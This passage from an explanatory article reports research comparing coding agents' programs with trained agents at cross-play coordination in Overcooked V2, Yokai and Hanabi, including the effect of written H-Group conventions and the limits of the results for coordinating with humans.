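| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |
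| Grounded, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |

On the wide demonstration layout, plain self-play agents lost about four-fifths of their score when paired with an agent from another training run, while GPT-6 Astra's programs lost 1%. On the grounded layouts, the self-play agents scored higher with copies of themselves than Astra's programs did, probably because a private code lets them avoid the penalty for using the button. With strangers, the self-play agents served so many wrong dishes that their scores were negative.

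The programs Chirra and colleagues examined cope with unfamiliar partners in several ways. In one written by Claude Fable 5.1 for a test-time layout, the cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including the possibility that they mean nothing. The cook updates the probability of each explanation after deliveries, as Bayesian Delegation does for task allocations. In a program by Astra, the informed cook leaves a marker, watches which ingredient its partner adds, and keeps using the markers that work. The partner's program can treat a changed marker as a correction, even after cooking has begun.

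Another of Astra's programs handles cooks who block each other. A cook carrying a finished dish has priority over one with a raw ingredient or an empty plate, who can step into a side bay. The waiting time varies slightly at random, so two copies of the program are less likely to keep moving in step.

The results were similar in Yokai, a game in which players secretly look at cards and move them to try to gather each colour into one connected group. They score more if they do this efficiently.

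| Version of Yokai | Best trained method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

With nine cards and perfect memory, agents trained by plain self-play scored 7.5 with copies of themselves and 1.6 in cross-play. Other-Play had the best cross-play score of the trained methods, at 4.8, and Off-Belief Learning scored 2.8.

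The models might have remembered good strategies from published work on these games. Chirra and colleagues checked this by asking them about Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts. The two Claude models they questioned named all six, but neither could reproduce one exactly. The researchers also designed two new layouts. On the first, Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while plain self-play agents fell from 90 to 31. On the second, Astra's programs scored 81 and 77, while plain self-play agents fell from 80 to 36. Memory of published solutions therefore cannot explain most of the advantage, although models trained on much the same text may also share ideas about what is sensible.

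### Hanabi with the conventions written down

Agents in zero-shot coordination are usually not allowed to agree on a strategy in advance, but human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before they start. A well-known set comes from a community called the H-Group. Under its rules, for example, a hint that picks out several cards normally refers to only one of them, which the partner should either play or avoid discarding.

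Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the H-Group's basic conventions in words. They then tested the agents' programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows those conventions, and with two bots trained on human games. All scores are out of 25.

| Method | With itself | With another run | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
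| Self-play with added randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The written conventions raised Fable's score with the Will-Hanabi bot from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.05 the bot scores with a copy of itself. They also made more elaborate moves possible, such as the three-player "finesse", in which a hint to one player leads the next player to infer that they hold a card that must be played first. Astra's programs started a finesse in fewer than 1% of suitable positions without the conventions and in 43% with them. Weaker models had trouble turning the text into a working program. GPT-5.5's cross-play score between runs fell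 from 13.0 to 7.4 when it received the conventions.

The coding agents still scored lower when paired with their own kind than the trained agents did when paired with theirs. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write a program that tracks everything a long game implies about the hidden cards, whereas a neural network can learn to do this from billions of moves. Their hybrid method trains a network by self-play but penalises it for departing from the moves a coding agent's program would make. The program steers the network towards the human conventions, and self-play improves its skill. The resulting agents did better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself.

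### Why the two studies disagree

The newer models account for part of the difference. Hayler and colleagues' code agents used models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote its program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues repeated that procedure with GPT-6 Astra, and its untested programs beat the best trained method in cross-play in all ten games and layouts except Hanabi.

Testing helped too, and mattered most for weaker models. These are cross-play scores on the wide demonstration layout.

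| Model | One attempt, no tools | First attempt with tools | After testing and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 14 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76 | 81 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 186 | 149 | 211 |

Across three models and ten games or layouts, revised programs did better in cross-play than first attempts in all 30 comparisons, and better than programs written without tools in 25. Access to programming tools helped little until the models used them to test their programs.

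The instructions may also explain some of the success. Chirra and colleagues told the models to avoid any private convention that would work only with a copy of the same program, which is close to the coordination-friendly definition. When they asked the models to maximise self-play instead, the more capable models scored higher with their copies but lost more in cross-play. More capable models are therefore better at both inventing and avoiding private conventions, and the goal they are given affects which they do.

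The games also differ in how much a player can learn about a partner. In Cat and Dog, Alice can send one signal and sees no reply before the score is final. A cook in Overcooked V2 has time to watch the other cook and switch codes if one isn't working. Even Grok 4.1 Fast, which averaged −0.75 when paired with a copy of itself in Cat and Dog, averaged 82 out of 100 in a ten-round game where scrambled signals kept players from using alphabetical order to coordinate.

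Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it usually gambled on a signal, while the programs it wrote for Overcooked V2 had cross-play scores between 129 and 202. Chirra and colleagues did not test their coding agents on Cat and Dog, so it is unclear whether a chance to revise would have led Sol to remove the wall. Self-play tests alone would not have encouraged that, because a private code scores 10 when Sol plays with a copy of itself, while removing the wall scores 5.

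### Cross-play and people

Cross-play between runs of one method is a useful first test, because if an agent cannot work with others made in the same way, there is little reason to expect it to work with a stranger. But Chirra and colleagues describe success on this test as necessary but not sufficient. In their Hanabi results, agents trained by self-play with added randomness scored 24.4 with agents from other runs, almost the same as with copies of themselves, but 11.6 with the bots trained on human games and 4.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. The runs had all converged on a way of playing that does not match human conventions.

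Pairing different companies' models is a harder test, and the coding agents did well on it. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, mixed pairs did better than the best trained methods did when agents from separate training runs were paired. GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 was the strongest combination. But the models were probably trained on many of the same books and websites, and all of them received instructions with the same meaning. A human partner would not have had those instructions or two hours to prepare.

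The bots trained on human games are a closer substitute for people. Fable's programs did about as well with them as the best Off-Belief Learning agents did, and the hybrids did better. But these bots reproduce patterns in recorded games, while a person who meets an unfamiliar partner may hesitate, experiment or change their approach. In Yokai, Astra and Fable's programs outscored a reference group of human pairs, who averaged 5.7 over 25 games with imperfect memory. Programs played with programs and people with people, so the comparison did not test mixed pairs.

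No people played with the coding agents in Chirra and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans. Written conventions could cause misunderstandings. A beginner who has never heard of the H-Group's rules might say "blue" only because a card is blue, and a program following those rules could take it as an instruction to play. Fable's score with the bots trained on human games fell slightly, from 19.3 to 18.2, when it followed the H-Group's rules.
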